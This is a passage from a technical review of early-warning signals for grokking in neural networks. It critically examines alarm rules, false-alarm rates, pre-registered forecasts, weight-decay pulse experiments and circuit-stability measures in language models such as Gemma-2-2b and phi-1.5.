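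The size of the weights counts as a training-set measure, but its signal came late every time. Golwala's explanation is that weight decay removes the unneeded weights only once the general solution is in place, which fits the final clean-up that Nanda and colleagues saw. The gradient average gave three early alarms, but all came at step 3,100, the first check after the baseline at step 3,000, so they may reflect an unusual baseline rather than a coming change.

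The baseline also affects the ratio. With 40% of the table in the training set, its alarm came 500 steps after the onset, and with 50% it came at the onset. Golwala concludes that with plenty of data the network reorganises and generalises at almost the same time. However, these networks generalised at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so an alarm that compares the present with step 3,000 could not have warned of it in advance.

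The rule based on the weights raised its alarm 12,600 steps before generalisation in the run on reorderings, but about 450 steps late on multiplication. Someone using it on a new task could not tell from the alarm whether generalisation was 12,600 steps away or had already happened. The ratio has a milder form of this problem. The onset came at 1.1 to 1.3 times the step of its alarm on multiplication, and at 3.7 times on reorderings.

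The three alarms in that run went off at steps 5,400, 7,600 and 7,700, but the network did not generalise until step 20,200. (Golwala's discussion places the last two near step 12,500, apparently confusing the step at which they went off with the number of steps by which they preceded generalisation.) Because the alarms were so close together and so far from the onset, they may all have responded to some earlier change, such as the network settling down after it had memorised the training set, though a single run is not enough to tell. Even if generalisation always follows an alarm, the alarm is of little use as a forecast when the gap may be 500 steps or 15,000.

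Golwala also tried using the ratio to end training early, 200 steps after the alarm. This saved 18.6% of the steps on average over five runs, but it stopped four of the five networks before they had finished learning, with held-out accuracies of 7%, 32%, 35% and 37%. The fifth reached 99%. The alarm would be more useful as a reason to continue a run that looks stuck.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a measure that uses only the weights and the training examples. Take two random batches of training examples, A and B. Train for one step on A and then one on B, return to the original weights, and repeat in the opposite order. If the gradients were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference. The distance between the two results therefore indicates how sharply the loss surface bends, and Xu divides it by the sizes of the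 two steps to get the "commutator defect":

$$D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

$\theta_{AB}$ denotes the weights after training on batch A and then batch B, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on those batches, and η is the step size. The alarm goes off when the median of five such measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

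Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, the network tracks how deeply brackets are nested, after training on only 50 strings. Xu dated the onset of generalisation to the point where held-out accuracy reached 98% and stayed there for three checks in a row. The alarm went off before the onset in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised and in all 15 bracket runs that did. It never went off in the remaining SCAN run. In one SCAN run it went off at step 3,000, which was 112,000 steps before the onset.

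These are the alarm and onset steps for three random starts at each of three settings:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.00005 | 1,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 14,500; 27,000; 14,000 |

On brackets, the alarm went off at the same step in every run, but the onset of generalisation varied by a factor of 2.6. In two of the SCAN runs, it went off at step 1,500, but one took four times as many steps as the other to generalise. At a given learning rate, the alarm gives very little information about when the network will generalise.

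Xu nevertheless argues that the lead time is predictable, because it follows a power law:

$$\text{lead time}=C\,t_{\text{onset}}^{\,\alpha}$$

For SCAN, the fitted exponent α is 1.18, and the curve accounts for 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.990). The exponent was 1.13 for Brackets and 1.27 in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic. Xu treats an exponent above 1 as a common property of grokking.

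The fit is much less informative than it looks. The lead time is the onset minus the alarm step, so if the alarm is always early, the lead nearly equals the onset and the two are bound to correlate. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 in all 11 SCAN runs would give an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985 in the same fit. Any fixed alarm time produces an exponent above 1, because subtracting a constant from the onset shrinks small values proportionally more than large ones. Taken literally, the SCAN formula also places the alarm before the first training step in any run that generalises later than about step 39,000.

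The leads also depend heavily on how one defines the onset. In a separate analysis, Xu dated the onset in the same three bracket runs to the first time they reached 95%, without requiring them to stay there. This reduced the leads from 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps to 400, 1,200 and 800.

The defect may still reflect something networks need to generalise. In Xu's experiments, pushing the weights in a direction that increased the defect made the bracket network generalise in about half the time, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the related weight movements delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. But a necessary condition that a network meets in the first few hundred steps is a poor predictor of when it will generalise, thousands of steps later.

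### How often the alarm is false

All of Golwala's reported networks that were left to train normally generalised, so these experiments give no false-alarm rate. Xu reports no false positives among six control networks trained without weight decay, but this only means that none of the six generalised. A false alarm would be a control in which the defect crossed its threshold. Xu also reports that in the earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect grew by a factor of 30 to 50 in controls that did not grok, while the alarm rule requires only a factor of ten. Unless the defect stayed below the rule's fixed floor of 20, the alarm would have gone off in those runs too.

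*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* does count both kinds of error. Every two steps, it records the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for each of 100 training examples. It summarises these 100 values by 19 quantiles (the levels below which 5% of the values lie, 10%, and so on), then fits a linear rule to how the quantiles change over a window of 500 steps. The error of the fit, called the residual, is small while the network changes in a regular way and large when it stops doing so. The main alarm requires the residual to exceed ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

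The task was addition modulo 97 with 40% of the table in the training set, and the onset was the first time held-out accuracy reached 99%. Of the 17 test runs, 5 generalised and 12 did not. These are the results of the main alarm and two simpler ones:

| Alarm rule | Caught before onset (of 5) | False alarms (of 12) | Share of these alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 31% |
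| Residual above 20 times baseline, once | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Residual above 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The main rule detected 80% of the runs that generalised (4 of 5) and gave false alarms in 50% of those that did not (6 of 12), so 40% of its alarms were right. Predicting generalisation in every run, without using the residual, would have been right 29% of the time (5 of 17). The improvement is small and could easily be luck, since ten runs picked at random from the 17 would have a 28% chance of including at least four of the five that generalised.

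For the four true alarms, the median lead was 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426. In the fifth generalising run, the alarm came after the onset. The main rule raised no alarms on 16 further runs from other random starts, 5 of which generalised. Its false-alarm and detection rates were therefore both zero, so the threshold of ten does not carry over reliably even to other random starts of the same network on the same task.

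The paper's abstract gives a more impressive figure, an AUROC of about 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen run that generalises scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. There are 5 × 12 = 60 such pairs, and 0.93 corresponds to 56 in the right order. But AUROC compares finished runs and does not measure whether an alarm came in time. A researcher in the middle of a single run has only a threshold to go by.

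The ranking also depends on how one turns a whole run into a score. In another comparison, on 22 runs, the paper scored each run by its highest residual, and the AUROC fell to 0.41, slightly worse than chance. The total size of the weights, scored the same way, reached 0.98, probably because the runs had different strengths of weight decay, which the size of the weights reflects directly. The paper also tested the signals as alarms, setting a threshold for each that allowed 50% false alarms in one group of runs and then applying it to another group. The residual detected three of four generalising runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, and the size of the weights detected none.

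Some of the six false alarms may not have been false, because the runs ended after 6,000 steps and some networks without weight decay in this set-up needed more than 500,000 steps to generalise. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) separates three kinds of run: those that would generalise with more training, those in which the network has settled on the wrong solution, and those in which the experimenter has deliberately prevented the network from learning the skill. An alarm in the first kind might be correct but very early, although it would still be wrong as a prediction for the next few thousand steps. The other two kinds are a fairer test of whether a measure can distinguish progress from a lack of it.

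### Forecasts with the rules fixed beforehand

Howe wrote down the alarm rules, the predictions and the conditions for giving up before collecting the test data. This matters because one can easily find a quantity that rises before the onset in runs one has already seen. The grokking part of the study covers 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Howe changed the training in some of them, for instance by holding the weights at a fixed size, and these changes moved the onset by a factor of up to 100. A forecaster could raise one alarm per run, and its false-alarm rate had to stay at or below 5%.

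On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps in advance, about 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising. It also worked on new runs of a similar kind. When Howe calibrated it on ordinary runs only and applied it to the altered ones, its lead fell sharply. The median lead of the weight-size signal fell to zero. The signals that had kept false alarms down stopped working when the training changed. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of notice, but it was more prone to false alarms.

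On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Some networks that had settled on the wrong solution showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they started to generalise. This is the most serious challenge to the measures tested only on networks that generalise, because it comes from the same family of tasks and from the runs those tests left out.

Howe also tried a probe that needs no labels, which would be useful for tasks where labels are scarce. At first it gave 34,200 steps of notice, the longest lead in the grokking part of the study. It then failed Howe's pre-specified confirmation test because it raised false alarms in new runs that had settled on the wrong solution. It turned out to have mostly detected Howe's changes to the training, not the approach of generalisation. Howe does not say whether the probe's inputs came from the training set or from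 held-out data, so even if the probe had passed, it would not have shown that training examples alone are enough to predict the transition.

The second half of the study reports much better forecasts for a skill whose development researchers understand well. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, it predicts "B". Before it can form, the network usually needs another component that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starts, and raised an alarm when this earlier component appeared. The order of the alarms matched the order in which the networks learned to copy almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training time.

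A threshold on the training loss matched the order equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps. Howe calls this a nowcast, because it detects the change as it happens. The two alarms would have looked equally good on rank correlation alone, so Howe argues that anyone testing an alarm should report both its rank correlation and its lead time.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because their language contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then designed a language in which looking back at the previous token is useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. Requiring some copying ability at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms and increased the median lead to 1,900 steps.

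The drawback of this repair is that the reliable alarm includes a behavioural test as well as knowledge of how the skill develops, because copying ability is measured by testing the model on random sequences that repeat. Howe describes the false-alarm rate as certified because there were no false alarms in 33 networks that could not learn the skill. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence).

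The timing is more informative than in Xu's experiments. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to onset, with the middle half of runs between 82.5% and 86.5%. Multiplying the alarm step by 1.19 therefore gives a usable estimate of the onset. Howe fixed a range around this multiple, then tested it at a new learning rate, where all five onsets fell within the range. Nobody knows why the fraction is so stable, or whether it holds for other skills.

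### Order that appears only in hindsight

In Nanda and colleagues' network, restricted loss began to fall thousands of steps before the jump. This loss is calculated from only the part of the network's output that follows the correct rule. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) examined whether it gives similar warning on another task. The network in that study receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). It trained on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. The correct answers form a checkerboard, so the rule-following part of the output is easy to isolate.

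In four runs, after a plateau of thousands of epochs, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary held-out loss. (An epoch is one pass through the training set, here a single training step.) Excluded loss, which is computed on the training examples with the rule-following part removed, kept falling until it rose again around the transition. Two measures from other earlier work were no better at predicting the transition. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training, and the share of the last hidden layer's activity that followed the checkerboard stayed near zero until the network generalised.

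So even a measure that uses the correct rule can give almost no warning. This is consistent with the earlier result on modular addition, but it means that an early warning on that task is not evidence of an early warning on others.

Lin and Wang found a much earlier change by disturbing the training. At a chosen point on the plateau they saved the complete state of the run and restarted it in ten versions. For 500 epochs, each version had slightly stronger or weaker weight decay than the usual 5.0, by between 0.05 and 0.25. They then restored the normal value, let training continue, and recorded how much the disturbance, or "pulse", had moved the onset:

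$$\Delta T=T_{\text{with pulse}}-T_{\text{without pulse}}$$

They repeated this every 25 epochs along the plateau. One run alone required 3,310 restarts, and the main experiments, on three tasks, required 239,260.

In that run, the network fitted its training set at epoch 375 and reached 95% held-out accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Pulses before about epoch 5,000 did not shift the onset of generalisation in a consistent direction. A clear pattern emerged between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, with larger increases in weight decay bringing generalisation forward by more and larger decreases delaying it by more. At that point, held-out accuracy was still no better than guessing, and the network was roughly 4,000 epochs from reaching 90%. The same pattern appeared in other runs and on the two other tasks, sparse parity and modular addition.

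The size of the weights would not have revealed this change. Over 30 runs on the parity task, their average size stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, and its changes were almost unrelated to the growth of the order (median correlation −0.03). Lin and Wang also compared the network produced by each pulse with the undisturbed one. A barrier of high held-out loss often separated the two solutions after early pulses but almost disappeared after late ones. They conclude that the network gradually becomes committed to one kind of solution, after which weight decay mainly affects how quickly it gets there.

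This is good evidence that the plateau has internal structure that the usual measures miss, but the 4,000 epochs do not amount to advance warning, because calculating ΔT requires held-out accuracy to determine when each version generalised. It also requires waiting until they have generalised, by which time the undisturbed run would normally have done so too. Lin and Wang found a similar order when they varied a different penalty on the weights, and the barrier in training loss also collapsed late in the plateau. But they used held-out accuracy to choose which checkpoints to compare.

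The method cannot have a false-alarm rate either, because a network that never generalises has no onset for a pulse to move, so its response cannot be compared with that of a network that does. Of 1,000 starts on the parity task, 177 reached 95% held-out accuracy within 10,000 epochs, and Lin and Wang analysed 30 that had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. To build an alarm, someone would have to find a response to the pulses that is immediately visible in the training examples, then check that it is absent from networks that never generalise.

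## Circuit stability: definition and evidence from finished language models

Several of the measures tested on small networks require knowing the rule the network has to learn. Nobody can write down the rule for most of what language models do, but the examples are often easy to sort into kinds. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, sorts examples this way to measure how consistently a model solves a task. The model probably applies one general method if the same internal connections matter for every kind of example, and several narrower methods if different connections matter for each kind. Sun's evidence comes from finished models, but *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* later applied the idea to models in training.

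### Scoring every connection

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Sun treats each MLP block as one node of a graph and splits each attention head into four nodes. A connection runs from one node to another if the output of the first feeds directly into the second. Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about two billion weights, has more than 79,000 such connections.

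Researchers who look for a circuit usually decide for each connection whether it is in or out. Finding the smallest set that still does the task is computationally intractable, and the result can change a lot with the cut-off. Sun avoids the decision by giving every connection e a score:

$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big]$$

Here M(x) is the model's output for prompt x, $M_{\{e\}}(x)$ is its output with the connection disabled, y is the correct answer, and L measures the error. The score is the average increase in error over the examples of a task. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit.

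In the experiments on arithmetic and logic, disabling a connection means replacing the value it carries with its value from a run on another problem of the same kind. A connection that only signals that the problem is an addition carries the same value in both runs, so its score is zero.

For L, Sun uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. It is zero for the intact model and positive after any change in these probabilities, whether the change favours the right answer or a wrong one. The soft circuit therefore identifies the connections that produce the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

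### Comparing subtasks

The next step is to divide the task into subtasks, such as sums that need a carry and sums that don't, and compute a soft circuit for each. Sun then ranks the connections by score within each subtask and compares the rankings using Spearman's correlation ρ. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. These are invented scores for a model with five connections:

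| Connection | Score without carry | Rank | Score with carry | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 0.10 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.01 | 5 | 0.04 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so for n = 5 connections

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8$$

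Sun calls two soft circuits α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α, so these two are equivalent at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.9.

For the task as a whole, one draws two subtasks at random, each with the probability that it has in the task, and averages the correlation over many draws. A researcher may consider several divisions of the same task, for instance by carrying and by number of digits, in which case the lowest average counts. A model is ε-circuit stable if

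$$\inf_{\mathcal S\in\mathscr P}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim\mathcal S}\big[\rho(c_s,c_{s'})\big]>\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathscr P$ is the collection of divisions and s and s′ are the two subtasks drawn from one of them.

If the two subtasks in the example are equally common, half of the draws pair a subtask with itself, where the correlation is 1, so the average is 0.9 rather than 0.8. The score therefore depends on how finely one divides the task. Two equally common subtasks with unrelated circuits would score 0.5, while 64 of them would score less than 0.02. If one of two subtasks accounts for 99% of the examples, the score is at least 0.98 even when their circuits have nothing in common. Sun wants rare subtasks to count for little, which is reasonable for judging a model overall, but this weighting would hide a change in a rare skill.

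Ranking also has a drawback, because swapping D and E in the example lowers the correlation as much as swapping A and B, even though D and E hardly matter. A real model has far more connections like D and E. Sun's ordinary circuit for Gemma-2-2b consists of the 200 highest-scoring connections, 0.25 per cent of the total. If those 200 changed places with 200 from the middle of the ranking and nothing else moved, the correlation would still be 0.99. So a correlation of 0.6 mostly reflects connections outside the circuit.

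### What the scores cost

Computing the scores exactly takes one run of the model for every connection and every example. With 79,000 connections and 1,000 examples, that is 79 million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with a linear estimate:

$$\Delta L\approx(e'-e)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

Here e is the value a connection carries on the original problem, and e′ is its value on the other one. Two forward passes, one for each problem, record these values for all connections. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives all the derivatives. For 1,000 examples, this takes 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, however many connections the model has.

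The estimate is rough. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, it explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores. But Syed and colleagues found that it recovered known circuits better overall than an established method based on exact runs.

It also fails completely with Sun's error measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is at its minimum for the intact model, so its derivative there is zero and every connection would score zero. Sun therefore uses a variant from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which averages the derivative over several points between the two problems. Sun uses five points, which multiplies the computation by a small factor. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this family of methods needs a small constant number of forward and backward passes.

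Measuring accuracy on held-out data takes less compute than measuring circuit stability, because it needs only forward passes, and about 60 examples are enough to detect a large jump. Circuit stability has the possible advantage of needing no held-out examples.

### Why reuse should go with generalisation

Sun first argues that a model has limited capacity, so if it learned a separate method for each length of number, it could store only finitely many and would have to fail beyond some length. A single method that works through the digits one by one, whatever the length, has no such built-in limit.

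The second argument is that separate mechanisms take more bits to describe than one shared mechanism, and a longer description weakens the compression bound on error. In the earlier example with 2,820 training sums, a 100-bit description guaranteed at least 89% accuracy. If the model instead used a separate 100-bit procedure for each of 64 subtasks, the description would grow to 6,400 bits and the guarantee would drop to 11%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) similarly treats a model's use of different circuits for differently worded versions of one task as a failure to compress.

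This argument supports a preference for shared circuits, but not a strong prediction. A model with a weak guarantee can still be accurate, because 64 separate procedures might all be right. Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits can implement the same procedure, and considers it a strength that the measure penalises such duplicates. But duplication need not make a description of the model much longer, because the description can define a procedure once and then list the places where the model repeats it.

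A model can reuse the same circuit and still be inaccurate. A model that never carried digits would use the same faulty method for every sum and get most long ones wrong. A high stability score therefore shows at most that the model is consistent. How often models reuse circuits varies with the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites cases of reuse, including one where a reworded prompt brought in extra connections, but warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

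### Addition in Gemma-2-2b

Sun's most detailed case study covers the addition of two numbers with one to eight digits each. This gives 8 × 8 = 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. Each prompt included three worked examples. Sun computed a soft circuit for every subtask and linked two subtasks if the correlation between their circuits was at least 0.6.

The linked subtasks fell into roughly five families:

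- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one family, and close to 1 every subtask is its own family. Sun also drew a two-dimensional map of the soft circuits, which uses no threshold, and the families appeared as separate groups there too. The single family at 0.4 suggests a common core of components for arithmetic, although some of the overlap may come from components that serve many tasks.

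Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that had fully learned it should do equally well on 2-digit + 6-digit sums and 6-digit + 2-digit sums. Since the two orders fall into different families, Sun expected a gap in accuracy, and tested it on 1,000 problems per subtask:

| Digits in the two numbers | Shorter number first | Longer number first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 58% | 79% |
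| 2 and 6 | 47% | 70% |
| 3 and 6 | 41% | 63% |
| 5 and 6 | 44% | 60% |
| 3 and 4 | 80% | 79% |
| 1 and 8 | 71% | 69% |

The top three rows show the only gaps above 20 points among the 28 pairs of unequal lengths. With 1,000 problems the margin of error is about three points, so sampling error doesn't explain these gaps. Putting the longer number first gave better results in 23 of the 28 pairs.

Sun gives no overall figure for how well circuit similarity predicts these gaps, but the published accuracies allow a rough check. In the seven pairs whose lengths differ by one digit, both orders belong to the same family, and swapping the numbers changed accuracy by 4 points on average. In the other 21 pairs, the two orders belong to different families, and the swap changed accuracy by 10 points on average. This agrees with Sun's account, though numbers of more unequal length might show larger gaps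 for unrelated reasons. Some pairs don't fit the pattern. The swap changed accuracy by 16 points for five- and six-digit numbers, within a single family, and by only 2 points for one- and eight-digit numbers, across families.

Sums of equal-length numbers give better evidence for separate methods. Accuracy was 67% for two six-digit numbers, 22% for a six-digit plus a seven-digit number, and 48% for two seven-digit numbers. A single digit-by-digit method would not be more accurate on two seven-digit numbers than on six digits plus seven. The soft circuits place equal-length sums in a separate family, which fits this pattern.

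But membership of that family doesn't imply success. Accuracy within it ranges from 94% for two-digit numbers to 22% for eight-digit numbers. Sun explains the decline by compounding errors: the model gets 95% of one-digit sums right, and longer sums require more such steps. To test this, Sun fitted the curve

$$y=b-c\,(0.95)^{ax},$$

where y is the accuracy, x is the total number of digits and ax is supposed to be the number of steps. The fit accounts for over 99% of the variation (R² > 0.99).

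The close fit is unsurprising, because the formula has three adjustable numbers and only has to match a handful of data points that decline smoothly. The fit also does not support the explanation. If each step failed 5% of the time, accuracy would fall quickly at first and then level off. The measured accuracy instead falls slowly at first and then faster, losing 1 point between one and two digits and 26 between seven and eight. The formula can follow that shape only if a is negative, which would mean a negative number of steps. Whatever the model reuses within a family evidently gets worse with length in some other way.

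The addition study is correlational. For example, how often different sums appear in the training text could have shaped both the circuits and the accuracy. One could test for a causal link by training the model to use the same circuit for both orders and checking whether the gap closes. Sun suggests training methods that might increase stability but does not try them.

### Parentheses in phi-1.5

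The second case study used phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights, which had to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not True)". Sun grouped the expressions by length, depth of parentheses and the operators they contained.

Parentheses don't change the value of an expression whose only operator is "not", so Sun expected a competent model to use the same circuit with and without them. Instead, the two sets of soft circuits differed significantly in a permutation test, which compares the measured difference with the differences found after shuffling circuits between the sets. Adding parentheses also cut accuracy by 40% and tended to reverse the model's answer.

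Parentheses can change the value of an expression that contains "and". "(Not False) and False" is false, whereas "not (False and False)" is true. Sun's own example, "(not False) and True", is true with either grouping. Sun expected different circuits here, and again found them. This time accuracy changed little when parentheses were added. Expressions that also contained "or" gave the same result.

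Sun concludes that more stability is not always better, and that how much is desirable depends on what one knows about the task. This is a serious limitation for a measure meant to replace held-out data. The circuits differed significantly in all three groups of expressions, but accuracy dropped sharply in only one, and the circuit comparison alone did not show which. Sun could make sense of the results only by knowing when parentheses matter.

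It is also debatable whether "and" expressions should use different circuits. A program that evaluates logic handles them all with one procedure, working out the innermost parentheses first. If phi-1.5 had used a single circuit and scored well, one could have taken that as evidence for the theory too. A prediction made before the measurement would have been more convincing, especially if it gave the expected size of the correlation.

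### Chain-of-thought prompting

In the third case study, Sun tested whether chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, can raise circuit stability. Sun hypothesised that these steps break a problem into simpler parts that the model can solve with the same components each time. The models judged whether statements about sport were plausible, such as one in which the footballer Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b, which have about 8 and 9 billion weights, both became more accurate, and their circuit stability rose significantly.

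Such statements have no obvious division into subtasks, so Sun split them at random into five groups. Sun acknowledges that random groups are not true subtasks. Because the groups all come from the same source, their soft circuits would be identical if each group were large enough, and any difference between them is sampling noise. The experiment shows that the scores became less noisy, but it provides little evidence about whether the model applies one method to different kinds of problem.

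The noise might have fallen simply because a chain of thought contains many more words than a bare answer, so each score may average over more of the model's output. This is a serious possibility because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that fast approximations like the one used here vary widely from one prompt to the next. Longer answers without any reasoning, scored in the same way, would have been a useful control. The significance test is also weaker than it looks, because the ten correlations come from pairing five groups. Each group appears in four pairs, so the correlations are not independent.

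### A larger test on arithmetic in words

Sun's case studies cover four models. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested a related idea on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They wrote each of 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format they located the 1% of units in the MLP blocks that contributed most to the model's answer, then measured the overlap with the units for digits. The overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number in either set.

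| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their units, whereas two random sets of the same size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the correlation for Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant. These comparisons have only 13 data points, and since the models differ so much in size, general ability could explain part of the pattern.

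Predictions for individual problems avoid that difficulty because they compare problems within one model. The more strongly a problem written in words engaged the digit circuit, the more likely the model was to solve it. This held in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. De Varda and colleagues then replaced the approximation with real interventions, copying the digit circuit's activity from one problem to another. The copied activity had more effect on problems that the model solved, and this link with accuracy was much weaker when they copied activity from random units instead. The result is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the approximation.

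The measure predicts failure better than success. The model almost always got a problem wrong when it barely engaged the digit circuit, but strong engagement did not reliably lead to a correct answer. This makes sense if a shared circuit is necessary but not sufficient for generalising across formats.

In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues found that answer entropy, a simpler signal, predicted correctness at least as well as the circuit measure. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words, and computing it requires only one forward pass and no correct answers. In English, entropy explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness and the circuit measure 11.0%. The figures were 20.4% and 5.3% in Spanish, and 11.1% and 6.0% in Italian. The circuit measure still added some information in all three languages, and it matched or outperformed classifiers trained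 on digit problems to recognise correct answers. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the circuit measure works or when it should fail.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using a wider range of tasks that included recalling facts and following instructions. Internal features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour best predicted correct answers on unfamiliar kinds of input. The evidence reasonably supports a link between internal mechanisms and generalisation in finished models, but there is less support for Sun's specific measure.

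### Memorised answers can also share a circuit

None of these experiments compares a memorising model with a generalising one. Sun only ran pretrained models on prompts, and did not establish which problems had been in their training text. Gemma-2-2b was surely trained on every one-digit sum and on almost none of the possible eight-digit ones, so its high accuracy on short sums may come partly from memorisation. The experiments also can't show when a model began to generalise, because each model was tested at only one point in its history.

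To work as a training-set measure, circuit stability would have to be lower in a network that has memorised its examples than in one that has learned the rule. It may not be, even for addition modulo 97. One could divide the training sums into those below 97 and those where the remainder rule applies. A network that uses rotations handles both groups the same way, so its stability should be high. But memorising the answers doesn't require treating the groups differently either. A network that has memorised them may use different neurons for different sums, but each score averages over more than a thousand sums, and the averages could be almost the same in both groups.

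Sun's choice of graph makes this more likely. Because an MLP block counts as a single node, two answers stored in different neurons of the same block can use the same connections. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that circuits made of whole blocks and attention heads overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks. A finer graph might separate stored answers from a general method, but it would have many more connections and probably noisier scores.

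In a control experiment, de Varda and colleagues located the digit circuit using only problems that Llama-3.1-8B had solved, and the circuit predicted success in the other formats. The prediction mostly disappeared when they used only problems that the model had got wrong. Choosing examples that a finished model answers correctly can therefore improve the measure. But once a grokking network has fitted its training set, it answers every training example correctly, both before and after it generalises, so the same selection would not exclude memorised answers.

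## Circuit stability during training: does it rise when a model generalises?

Sun tested only finished models. *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, hypothesises that, for a fixed task, grokking occurs "precisely when" the stability of a model's circuits across subtasks increases, and forgetting when it decreases. If stability has Sun's meaning here, a model should grok, or begin to generalise, when the same connections start to matter for every kind of example. The evidence is a case study of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion weights, on factual retrieval, logical and commonsense reasoning, and bias evaluation.

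No full paper appears to be publicly available, and the abstract contains no numbers. It mentions evidence for the hypothesis, but not how much stability changed, how many runs there were, or how the timing compared with held-out accuracy. The hypothesis is clear enough to test, but too little evidence has been published to judge it.

The abstract also describes grokking as the point where "memorization abruptly ends", which is not quite the usual definition. A model that stops relying on memorised answers may have learned the rule or may have got worse, and only its accuracy on new examples shows which.

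The abstract presents circuit stability as the first measure of grokking and forgetting that does not depend on the architecture or the task. Li and colleagues' routing measure applies only to mixture-of-experts models. A general measure would be useful because, according to Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), existing accounts of grokking are often task-specific. But a measure that can be computed on any transformer may not work on all of them, and a case study of one model can't show that it does.

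### What a test would need

"Precisely when" is a strong claim. It implies that stability rises in every run that generalises, at about the onset, and does not rise in the same way in runs that never do. Testing this would take:

- circuits computed only on training examples, with the subtasks chosen beforehand
- held-out accuracy at the same checkpoints, used only to date the onset
- control runs that memorise the training set but never generalise
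- several random starts for each setting

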